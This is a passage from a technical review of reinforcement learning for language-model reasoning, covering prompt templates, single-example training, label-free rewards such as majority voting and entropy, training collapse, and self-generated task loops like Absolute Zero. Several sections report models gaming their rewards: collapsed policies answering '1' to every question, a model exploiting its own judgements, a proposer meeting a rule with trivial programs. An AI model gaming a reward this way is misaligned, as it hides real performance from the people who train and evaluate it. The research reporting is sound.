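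The same study then trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each template on four sets of questions. Before training, the model averaged 7.9%, 24.2% or 33.1%, depending on the template, but with a suitable set of questions it reached about 40% with every template. The same model therefore gained about 32 points with the first template and only 7 with the last, and much of the larger gain came from undoing damage that the template had done.

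The template also changed which tasks were useful. With DeepSeek's template, the policy's performance levelled off lower when it trained on narrow question sets. With Qwen's template, training on GSM8K gave the best result, even though its 8,000 grade-school problems are much easier than the test questions. A builder who compared task sets under only one template could misjudge which set is better.

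A weaker starting model gave a different result. Reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, a general model from Meta. After further pretraining on mathematical text, the same model gained far more from the same kind of training, an improvement that a better reward alone could not have produced.

### Training on one example

If training mostly brings out what the starting model can already do, it may need very few tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, filling each batch with 128 copies of it and sampling eight answers to each copy. The model's score on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on a set of 1,209 problems that included the chosen one.

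The problems that worked best were ordinary. One requires finding the speed of the wind on a sail, and its last step is the cube root of 2,048. The stored answer is 12.8, although the root is closer to 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 (or 12.70) in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. Almost every other problem that Wang and colleagues tried raised the score by at least 28 points. The exceptions were a problem with a wrong stored answer, which raised it by 18, and one that the model could hardly ever solve, which raised it by 9.

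Much of the improvement came from fixing the format. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the verifier could extract, right or wrong, the MATH500 score still rose by about 29 points. With the sail problem, rewarding correctness produced a score 7.4 points higher. As a rough comparison, the same untrained model scored 61.8% on MATH500 in the template study when given only the questions. Although the two studies used different evaluation settings, together they suggest that well over half of the headline gain was ability the model already had but did not show with the original prompt.

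The stored answer still affected the score. In a separate set of runs, the standard set-up reached 74.8%. When Wang and colleagues replaced 12.8 with 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives, the score fell to 57.0%. With 929,725, which the model never gives, it was 64.4%. If the stored answer is a plausible wrong one, training rewards the model for giving it and so reinforces the error, whereas an answer the model never gives earns no reward. The next section covers rewards that use no stored answers.

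Results with other starting models make the finding less general than the headline. The table gives average scores over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Starting model | Before training | Sail problem only | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, without the mathematical specialisation | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
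| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already trained on long worked solutions | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |

Training on one problem works nearly as well as training on the full set for the specialised Qwen models. It falls well short for the general Qwen model and the one trained on worked solutions, and neither set improves Llama much.

The result from "one training example" also depended on other data. To rank the candidates, Wang and colleagues first trained the model for 500 steps on all 1,209 problems and recorded how much its accuracy on each one varied. This selection probably matters less than it seems, because many of the problems worked. Their stopping rule is a bigger concern. They saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the six test benchmarks, so they chose the model using the same benchmarks they used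 to evaluate it. The runs on 1,209 problems had the same advantage, so the comparison is more reliable than the absolute scores.

The stopping rule determines which version of the policy people see, so they don't see any later decline. Almost all the Llama runs had begun to get worse before step 200. Training reward is a poor guide to when to stop. Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on their training set often correlated only weakly with accuracy on other problems.

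*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the finding to other subjects, reporting that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology. Training on a synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects worked better than training on any natural one. With this approach, people put their effort into designing one task instead of collecting thousands.

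### How a fixed set wears out

As a policy improves on a fixed set of tasks, it gradually uses up their training signal. If it solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail, and so give no signal, is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Solve rate | Groups with no signal | Useful groups per 1,000 tasks | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 992 | 8 |
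| 0.75 | 10% | 900 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 43% | 570 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 337 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 77 | 104 |

Raising the policy's solve rate on a task from 50% to 90% removes less than half of the signal. Raising it from 90% to 99% removes most of what is left, and each useful group then takes about seven times as many rollouts. The formula is symmetrical, so tasks that the policy solves 1% of the time are as wasteful as those it solves 99% of the time. A real set contains tasks of many difficulties, and some of the hard ones become useful as the easy ones stop providing signal. Once the policy has mastered most of the set and still can't solve the rest, more passes through it achieve little.

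Li and colleagues describe the same mismatch between a static dataset and a changing learner, in which material that is too hard can make training unstable and material that is too easy stops improving the model. Yang and colleagues add that a fixed dataset may no longer expose a policy's weaknesses, which generated tasks could still reveal.

Yu and colleagues found that, as training went on, the model answered a growing share of questions correctly every time. Their response, called dynamic sampling, discards every question whose answers are all right or all wrong and generates answers to more questions until the batch is full. Adding it raised the system's AIME score from 42% to 50%. It was the last of five cumulative additions, so the eight-point gain does not measure how much dynamic sampling would achieve alone. The final system beat the 47% that DeepSeek-AI had reported for the same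 starting model, in half as many training steps.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, tested dynamic sampling with groups of eight and found that it used much more computation without improving accuracy. Its explanation is that the filter can remove the correct answers to a question and leave only worse ones to compare. But the published method keeps or discards a question with all its answers, so the result may reflect a different implementation. Yu and colleagues agree that the method generates more answers, but they report little change in total training time because the model needed fewer steps.

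*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises the more basic objection that dynamic sampling gives every question the same number of attempts, so it usually discards the hardest questions and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. For example, if a model solves a question 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that 16 attempts will produce no correct answer. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of attempts, so that a hard question can get enough to produce a correct answer. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling and gives extra weight to the rare correct answers on hard questions. It still trains on the 17,000 problems from *DAPO*, more than a year after their release.

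These methods get more out of the existing tasks without adding any. If a policy solves each task 99% of the time, dynamic sampling has to generate about 13 groups to keep one. Later sections cover methods in which the model writes new tasks, often with a reward for keeping them at a useful difficulty.

The one-example experiments show that a model can keep improving by training on a task it has nearly mastered. Accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% before step 100, but the average test score rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Part of the reason is that the problem was copied many times. At a solve rate of 99%, about ten of 128 groups of eight attempts would still provide a training signal. Wang and colleagues also added a term to the objective that encourages varied answers, and without it the test score improved little after step 150. Late in the run, after more than a million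 attempts at the sail problem, the model surrounded its correct working on it with multilingual gibberish but still answered test questions normally.

### The case for fixed experience

If the tasks, environment and reward stay the same, a lasting rise in reward has to come from a change in the policy, not from easier tasks. The gain can still be false, since the policy may overfit to the training questions or exploit a flaw in the verifier, but these problems are easier to look for when nothing else has changed.

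Fixed tasks also let researchers trace a gain to its cause. The template study changed the prompt and kept the questions the same, so it could separate the prompt's effect from that of the questions. Wang and colleagues could compare one problem with 1,209 for the same reason. If each policy had received tasks suited to its own progress, the runs would have differed in their training data as well as in the setting under study, and no one could have told which difference caused the gain.

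People can also inspect fixed tasks before training begins. Reading all 17,000 problems in *DAPO* at a minute each would take about 280 hours, which is realistic for a small team. The team could find wrong answers, duplicates or missing subjects, and correcting the file would fix those faults for every later run. When a training loop generates new tasks at every step, people can usually check only a sample, and the policy may have trained on a faulty task before anyone sees it. A builder who moves to generated tasks can keep some of these advantages by holding back a fixed, inspected set and testing every version of the policy on it.

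## Replacing the human-made reward while the tasks stay fixed

A developer can keep the questions and delete the stored answers. In the baker's question, the four rollouts ended in 27, 17, 72 and 27. Without the stored 27, a program can still count the rollouts' answers, treat the most common one as the label and reward the rollouts that match it. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so GRPO makes the same update as before. The vote picks 27 because the two wrong answers differ. If both had been 72, the vote would have been tied.

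Replacing the human-made reward changes R in the objective but not D or M. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) divides rewards that need no human labels into intrinsic ones, which come from the model's own outputs, and external ones, which come from something outside the model, such as a code interpreter. A reward based on the probability the model assigns to a supplied answer combines the two, because a person provides the answer and the model provides the score.

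| Reward | Score for one rollout | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 | Questions, and a rule for extracting and comparing answers |
| Low entropy | −(H₁ + … + Hₙ) ÷ n, where Hₜ is the policy's uncertainty at token t | Questions |
| Self-certainty | (K₁ + … + Kₙ) ÷ n, where Kₜ is the distance between an even spread over all tokens and the policy's probabilities at token t | Questions |
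| Likelihood of a reference answer | The probability that the policy gives the reference answer after its own reasoning | Questions and reference answers |
| Execution | 1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0 | Questions, tests or formal rules, and the software that applies them |

### A vote among the model's own answers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, the policy gives the correct one with probability p, and five rollouts vote. The label is correct if at least three of the five are:

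P(correct label) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68.

| Solve rate | Correct label with 5 votes | Correct label with 65 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1% | under 1% |

More votes help only where the correct answer already leads. At a solve rate of 0.4, they make the wrong label almost certain.

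Training then reinforces whichever answer has the most votes. Suppose two of the five rollouts are correct and three give the same wrong answer. The wrong answer becomes the label, so the wrong rollouts get an advantage of +0.82 and the correct ones get −1.22. The update makes the correct answer rarer, and the next vote is even more likely to be wrong. With an answer key, the same five rollouts would have made the correct answer more common.

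A question that the policy never solves has no effect on training when an answer key determines the reward. If a vote among the policy's answers determines it instead, the question still produces an update whenever the wrong answers differ, and that update favours the most common mistake.

Majority voting is safer on questions with many possible answers, because a correct answer can win with a small share of the votes if the mistakes are scattered. It can still fail when many rollouts make the same mistake. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the majority can reflect a systematic bias, and that a vote discards all other information about the distribution of answers.

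### The gains from test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used majority vote to train models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. This method is called test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the model produced 64 answers for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The table shows average accuracy in percent before and after a separate training run on each benchmark. AMC is another American mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

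| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

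These scores are not comparable with ordinary test results, because the models were trained on the test questions. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on, and its MATH-500 score was close to that of a training run that used the true answers.

Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, below its 36.3% on the middle level. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those questions, its answers averaged 624 tokens and it scored 71.2%. A model that does worse on easier questions and often writes almost to the limit is probably failing to stop and state its answer. The template study also supports this explanation, since the same untrained model did far better with a suitable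 prompt. On the hardest level, training raised accuracy by 16.8 points.

Zuo and colleagues also ask why training works when the vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. A wrong answer correctly gets zero reward whenever it differs from the voted answer, even if the voted answer is also wrong. They call this a "lucky hit", and it happened often because the most common answer made up only 16.6% of predictions.

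The 92% accuracy is limited evidence that the rewards are useful for training. Only about 13% of the model's attempts were correct, so a verifier that gave every attempt zero would have been right about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it. The positive rewards determine which answers become more likely, and when a question has a wrong label, they all go to a wrong answer.

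Still, the policy can improve on the first vote. He and colleagues report that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.8% by voting over 1,024 answers, while the trained model averaged 68.1% on single attempts. (They label this comparison AIME 2024, but the trained score matches the AMC result in the table.) Practice on one question can improve the model's answers to others and so change later votes.

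### Confidence as the reward

A vote needs final answers that a program can compare. A confidence reward uses only the probabilities that the policy assigns as it writes. Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible tokens

Entropy, H, is lower when a model is more certain of the next token. With two possible tokens at 50% each, H is 0.69, and at 90% and 10% it is 0.33. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used negative entropy as the only reward in a method called EM-RL. On Qwen-7B, they report results equal to or better than those of standard reinforcement learning with 60,000 labelled examples. They also reduced entropy while a 32-billion-parameter model was answering, without training it, and it matched or beat GPT-4o on a scientific coding benchmark.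 This supports their view that pretrained models have abilities that ordinary sampling does not bring out.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the external reward in GRPO with self-certainty. Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the policy's probabilities, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it rises as the policy rules out more of them, whereas entropy mostly reflects the likely tokens.

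Voting can also work on free text if the program compares meanings. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups answers that mean the same thing and rewards each answer according to the size of its group. It drops questions on which the model's answers are too uncertain or too uniform.

None of these rewards distinguishes justified from unjustified confidence. The order of training also matters. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), reducing entropy after ordinary reinforcement learning steadily lowered scores on four mathematics benchmarks, but when entropy was reduced first, reinforcement learning then raised them.

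### Reference answers and execution results

Some methods described as "verifier-free" still use human answers. VeriFree, from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), lets the policy write its reasoning, appends the reference answer from the dataset and uses that answer's probability as the reward:

reward = π(reference answer | question, reasoning)

If the reference answer is 27 and the policy would write it 90% of the time after a given line of reasoning, an exact-match verifier returns a reward of 1 in 90% of samples and 0 in the rest. VeriFree returns 0.9 every time, so the average reward is the same but less noisy. VeriFree also trains the policy to produce the reference answer, and weights that training by the same probability.

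Multiplying token probabilities gives tiny numbers for long answers. If each token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00001. *RLPR* (2025) averages the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.8 here, so it can handle longer answers in subjects where no program can check correctness.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, compares this reward and two verifiers with human judgements on general questions. A randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time with the average-probability reward, 69% with a model acting as verifier and 61% with a rule-based verifier. But the reward still gives too little credit to reasoning that leads to a correct answer worded differently from the reference, because the policy then gives the reference wording a low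 probability.

Execution rewards depend on people to specify how answers are checked. Programming problems usually each need their own tests, but for some other types of problem, one rule can check every answer. For example, a program can check a proposed integral by evaluating it numerically at a few points, even if finding the integral is hard. He and colleagues consider execution rewards more promising for long training runs, because a compiler or proof checker does not become less reliable as the policy changes. However, the check covers only what people specified, so a program can pass weak tests and still be wrong.

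He and colleagues used a less independent check in their own experiment. They trained small Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge its own attempts against written rules. This led to higher accuracy on new puzzles than a reward based on the model's confidence. Around step 200, the model being trained began to exploit its own judgements, but the accuracy of those judgements then recovered to above 50%. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts, whereas the base version of the same size learned with only one of them. He and colleagues classify this reward as external, although the model still gives the verdict. The experiment shows that self-judgement can work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

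### The rise and the collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied majority voting to larger training sets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 questions per step and 32 rollouts per question, and tested it on separate competition problems. With 12,000 questions from the MATH dataset, or 919 from past AIME exams, training with majority voting matched the best results of training with real answers.

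On the 17,000 problems from *DAPO*, the voting run matched the run with real answers at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Its peak was 75% of the final performance of the run with real answers, which kept improving. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed on the *DAPO* problems too.

After 1,200 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the question. This policy is optimal under a majority vote because every rollout agrees and so earns the full reward. An answer key prevents this because different questions have different answers.

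He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the *DAPO* problems with five intrinsic rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their most stable voting run lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per question, but stayed stable for a full pass with eight. This fits the two-answer calculation, in which extra votes make the leading answer win more often. The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

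The type of failure depended on the reward. Multiplying token probabilities favoured very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with voting and self-certainty rewards. He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable for all intrinsic rewards, but some of their self-certainty runs stayed stable while improving little. Their evidence that intrinsic rewards fail to produce lasting gains is therefore stronger than their evidence that these rewards always lead to collapse.

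### Why training sharpens existing preferences

He and colleagues explain both the rise and the collapse as sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on answers that the model already prefers. For majority voting with a penalty of strength β, they calculate where an update would end if it ran to completion:

new odds of the leading answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, a leading answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80%, 92% and 97% over three complete updates, whether or not it is correct. Real updates move only part of the way. The calculation assumes that the same answer keeps winning, but with five votes and a 60% leader, the other answer would win about a third of the time. The usual training runs also had no such penalty, so the formula describes them only in idealised form.

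The experiments on individual problems support it more directly. He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a model separately on each of 25 problems. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it started with.

Sharpening on one problem can still help with another. After training on six problems where its most confident attempts were mostly wrong, the model began to solve two problems outside the training set. Those two were favourable cases because the model's most confident attempts at them were already usually correct.

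### When to use these rewards, and when to stop

Majority voting is safest with small question sets. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 questions, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model's answers to each question in a small set soon agree, which removes the training signal before the model learns to give one answer to everything, while in a large set new questions keep pushing it towards consistency.

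Benchmark scores rose even when He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which nearly every initial vote was wrong. That gain cannot have come from learning the right answers to those questions. It may have come from better formatting or more decisive reasoning, and some models improve even with random rewards. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the votes were accurate.

The choice of starting model matters more than its size. With majority voting on the *DAPO* problems, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5B model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions remained stable. Qwen3-4B collapsed earlier than Qwen3-1.7B. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models generally gained more, but they trained the models on small test sets.

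He and colleagues propose choosing a model for ordinary reinforcement learning by how long it takes to collapse. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on real answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs. The test requires an answer key, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones, although they describe it as label-free.

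A developer with a large question set can reduce the risk in several ways. Shafayat and colleagues tracked accuracy on about 170 questions with known answers, 1% of the *DAPO* problems, which let them stop training at the right time. They also avoided collapse within their training budget by using only the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without labels by how strongly the model's answers agreed. In another method, the model voted on the labels once, before training, and the labels then stayed fixed. This stabilised training and worked about as well as updating the labels. Wrong labels stay wrong, but the model is no longer rewarded for giving the same answer to every question.

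Other methods change the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to correct popular wrong answers, which brings outside evidence back into the reward.

During training, the following signals can warn of collapse:

| Signal in the log | Warning sign | Needs labels? |
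|---|---|---|
| Reward from the vote | A sudden jump towards 1 | No |
| KL divergence from the starting model | A sharp rise at the same time | No |
| Length and content of answers | Very short answers, repetition or incoherent text | No |
| Final answers to different questions | The same answer appears everywhere | No |
| Accuracy on held-out questions | A fall while the training reward rises | Yes, for a small set |

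No single signal is enough to detect collapse. A high voting reward can be harmless, as on the easy third of the *DAPO* problems, where it settled at around 0.9. Entropy falls whether a policy becomes reliably correct or reliably wrong, and it can also be high in a collapsed model. The one in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment produced highly random text before its fixed answer. Held-out accuracy is the most direct test, so a developer who trains without labels still has good reason to keep a few for testing.

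This training may bring little benefit to a system that already takes a majority vote among its answers. Shafayat and colleagues compared majority votes over 32 answers before and after training on the test questions and found only limited gains.

Changing the reward also doesn't give the model new problems to practise on. A model trained by voting on 40 AMC problems can become more consistent on them and apply useful habits to other questions. But once its answers to each problem are unanimous, it needs new problems, which people can write or the model can generate.

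## Having the model write its own tasks

When the model writes its own tasks, the task distribution D is no longer fixed but depends on the policy's weights. A proposer writes the tasks and a solver attempts them, though the two are often the same model with different prompts. The proposer can keep adjusting the difficulty as the solver improves. This setup needs a way to check answers to new problems and an incentive for the proposer to write useful problems rather than trivial, impossible or repetitive ones.

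### Three earlier systems

Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained an agent that alternates between two roles, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts in a simulated world for a while and stops. Bob then has to undo what she did or, in a world that can be reset, reach the same end state himself. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, the rewards are:

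Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

The constant γ only scales the reward. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, Alice earns 7γ, but she earns nothing if Bob also takes 5. Her best strategy is to find tasks that are quick for her and slow for Bob, so the tasks get harder as Bob improves. When Bob's task is to repeat what Alice did, it is guaranteed to be possible because she has already reached the end state. People still built the world and chose the final test tasks.

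*STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) has a language model, rather than people, write the worked solutions it trains on. The model writes out its reasoning for a question, and the method keeps the reasoning only if it ends in the known answer. For questions the model gets wrong, the method reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. The model then trains on the kept reasoning, and the process repeats. People supplied the questions, the answers and a few worked examples to imitate.

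In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues gave GPT-3 175 tasks written by people and had it write about 52,000 more instructions with example inputs and outputs, discarding those that closely resembled existing ones. Training GPT-3 on these tasks made it better at following instructions, even though nothing checked the outputs. An expert who reviewed 200 of the generated tasks found that 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 54% of the tasks were correct in every part.

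A language model can write endlessly many computer programs, and an interpreter can compute what each one does. Tasks based on programs can therefore be checked reliably, as Alice's could, without being limited to simple simulated worlds. They are narrower than what GPT-3 could write, which covered almost any subject but came with no check.

### One cycle of the Absolute Zero Reasoner

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues built a loop on this basis, called the Absolute Zero Reasoner. It begins with one human-written program, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The untrained model reads this example and writes more programs until it has 256 valid ones. Its weights do not change during this stage. Zhao and colleagues say the model could also start without any example.

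Once training begins, the model reads six of its earlier tasks and a request for something different, then writes a program and an input for it. Suppose the program takes a list of numbers, drops the even ones, adds up the rest and multiplies the sum by how many numbers are left. For the input [3, 4, 5], the interpreter keeps 3 and 5 and returns 8 × 2 = 16. The loop now has a program, an input and an output, and can hide any one of them.

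| Task type | The solver sees | The solver must produce | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input | The output | 16 |
| Abduction | The program and the output | An input that gives this output | [3, 4, 5] or any other that works, such as [1, 7] |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short message | A program that also works on hidden inputs | From [1] → 1, [2, 3] → 3 and [3, 5] → 16, a program that does the same |

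In abduction tasks, the interpreter runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs, because several inputs can give the same result. For induction tasks, the proposer takes an existing program, writes new inputs for it and adds a hint. The hint narrows the choice, since infinitely many programs fit any small set of examples. Some of the inputs are hidden from the solver, so it can't earn the reward with a program that just lists the answers it was shown.

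A task must pass three checks before it reaches the solver. The program must run without an error and return something. It must not use modules on a banned list, which includes those for random numbers, dates and running other programs. It must also give the same output when the interpreter runs it twice. A program that picks one of two values at random would pass this last check half the time, but the banned list should catch most such programs. The checks establish that a task has a definite answer, but not whether it is worth practising on.

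To score the proposer, the solver attempts each new task eight times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is:

1 − p, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

A task solved in two attempts out of eight therefore earns the proposer 0.75. Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward because it is meant to estimate how much the solver could learn from the task. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a formatting error. The proposer also loses a point when its task fails the checks.

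One update then trains both roles. A batch contains 64 items for each combination of role and task type, 384 in all. GRPO would compare several attempts at the same question, but here each item competes with the others of its own role and type:

advantage = (reward − mean for that role and type) ÷ standard deviation for that role and type

Suppose half of the 64 deduction answers are correct and the rest are wrong but well formatted. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so a correct answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. Unlike in GRPO, a task the solver always gets right still produces an update, because its correct answer is compared with failures on other tasks. However, that update reinforces something the solver already does reliably.

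Every valid task goes into a collection, whatever reward it earned. The next cycle draws its six examples from this collection and reuses old tasks from it when the proposer writes too few valid ones.

### Results by model size

Zhao and colleagues trained several models with this loop for up to 500 steps, then tested them on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems. None of the test problems came from the training loop. The table gives average scores in percent, and the overall score is the average of the two columns before it.

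| Starting model | Code | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

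Among the three coding models, larger models gained more. The difference came entirely from mathematics, since the 14B model gained slightly less in code than the 3B model. On tasks like those in training, the 3B model levelled off after about 200 steps while the larger two kept improving.

The Absolute Zero Reasoner's lead over earlier models comes partly from its starting model. The version built on a 7B coding model scored 50.4%, 1.8 points more than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model of this size, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen model. From that same starting point, the Absolute Zero Reasoner reached 46.8%, 1.8 points less than Open-Reasoner-Zero and about level with Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version (46.7%), which had trained on a large amount of curated data. Training on self-generated problems can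 thus come close to training on human-curated ones.

The transfer from programs to mathematics is more impressive. The Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 15.2 points in mathematics, while two earlier models trained from the same 7B coding model on 22,000 curated programming problems gained 3.6 and 4.6. Some of the 15.2 points may come from better formatting and more complete answers, since changing the prompt alone can move a Qwen model's mathematics score by tens of points. The Llama model, which doesn't show such large effects elsewhere, gained only 3.4 points, slightly less than it gained from training on 8,500 human-curated problems.

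To test how much of this depends on training the proposer, Zhao and colleagues repeated the run on the general Qwen model with parts of the system removed.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |
| Without induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Without earlier tasks as examples | 43.8 |
| Proposer prompted but not trained | 45.4 |
| Full system | 46.8 |

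The loop gained 5.6 points when the proposer received no reward of its own, compared with 7.0 when it did. The unrewarded proposer still changed during the run because it shared its weights with the solver. Showing the proposer its earlier tasks mattered more than rewarding it for difficulty, perhaps because the examples led it to write a wider range of programs. These are single runs on one model, so a difference of a point or two is uncertain.

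### What people designed in a system with "zero data"

Zhao and colleagues chose Python, the three task types, the validity checks and the formula for the proposer's reward. They also wrote the prompts, which ask for tasks that need algorithmic reasoning and describe the induction task as an IQ test. The abstract of the conference version of *Absolute Zero* states more exactly that the system does without "external human or distillation data". Distillation data is material a stronger model writes for a weaker one to learn from.

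The loop isn't closed, because the interpreter supplies dynamics and checks throughout training. People set the goal once, through the task types and prompts, and the content comes from weights pretrained on human text.

The design took much human trial and error. In one variant, about half of the new programs had to build on earlier ones, to make the tasks progressively harder. But the model often wrote programs that just returned an earlier program's output, which satisfied the rule without adding difficulty. A fourth task type, in which the solver predicted what error a faulty program would raise, brought no noticeable improvement, and neither did extra rewards for complicated or unusual programs. Starting from human-written problems from the programming site LeetCode gave an early lead on coding tests that later disappeared, and it led to lower mathematics scores.

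Other attempts to make the tasks harder lowered performance. It dropped sharply when Zhao and colleagues removed the comments from the generated programs. In their view, the comments carry hints from the proposer to the solver, and some tasks become impossible without them. People made all these choices after seeing each variant's results, so human judgement shaped the curriculum even though no person wrote its problems.

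### Loops without an interpreter

Most questions are not written as programs. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) started with two copies of the same model and trained them in turn, one as a challenger that writes mathematics problems in ordinary language and the other as a solver. They used the majority vote of the solver's answers as the label for each problem.

While the challenger trains, the solver answers each of its questions several times. The reward depends on p, which here is the share of answers that agree with the most common one:

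challenger's reward = max(0, 1 − 2 × the distance of p from 1/2 − repetition penalty)

The penalty grows with the number of similarly worded questions in the batch. The challenger then stays fixed while it writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. A question enters the solver's training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The lower limit removes questions that are probably unclear or far too hard, and the upper limit removes those the solver already answers consistently.

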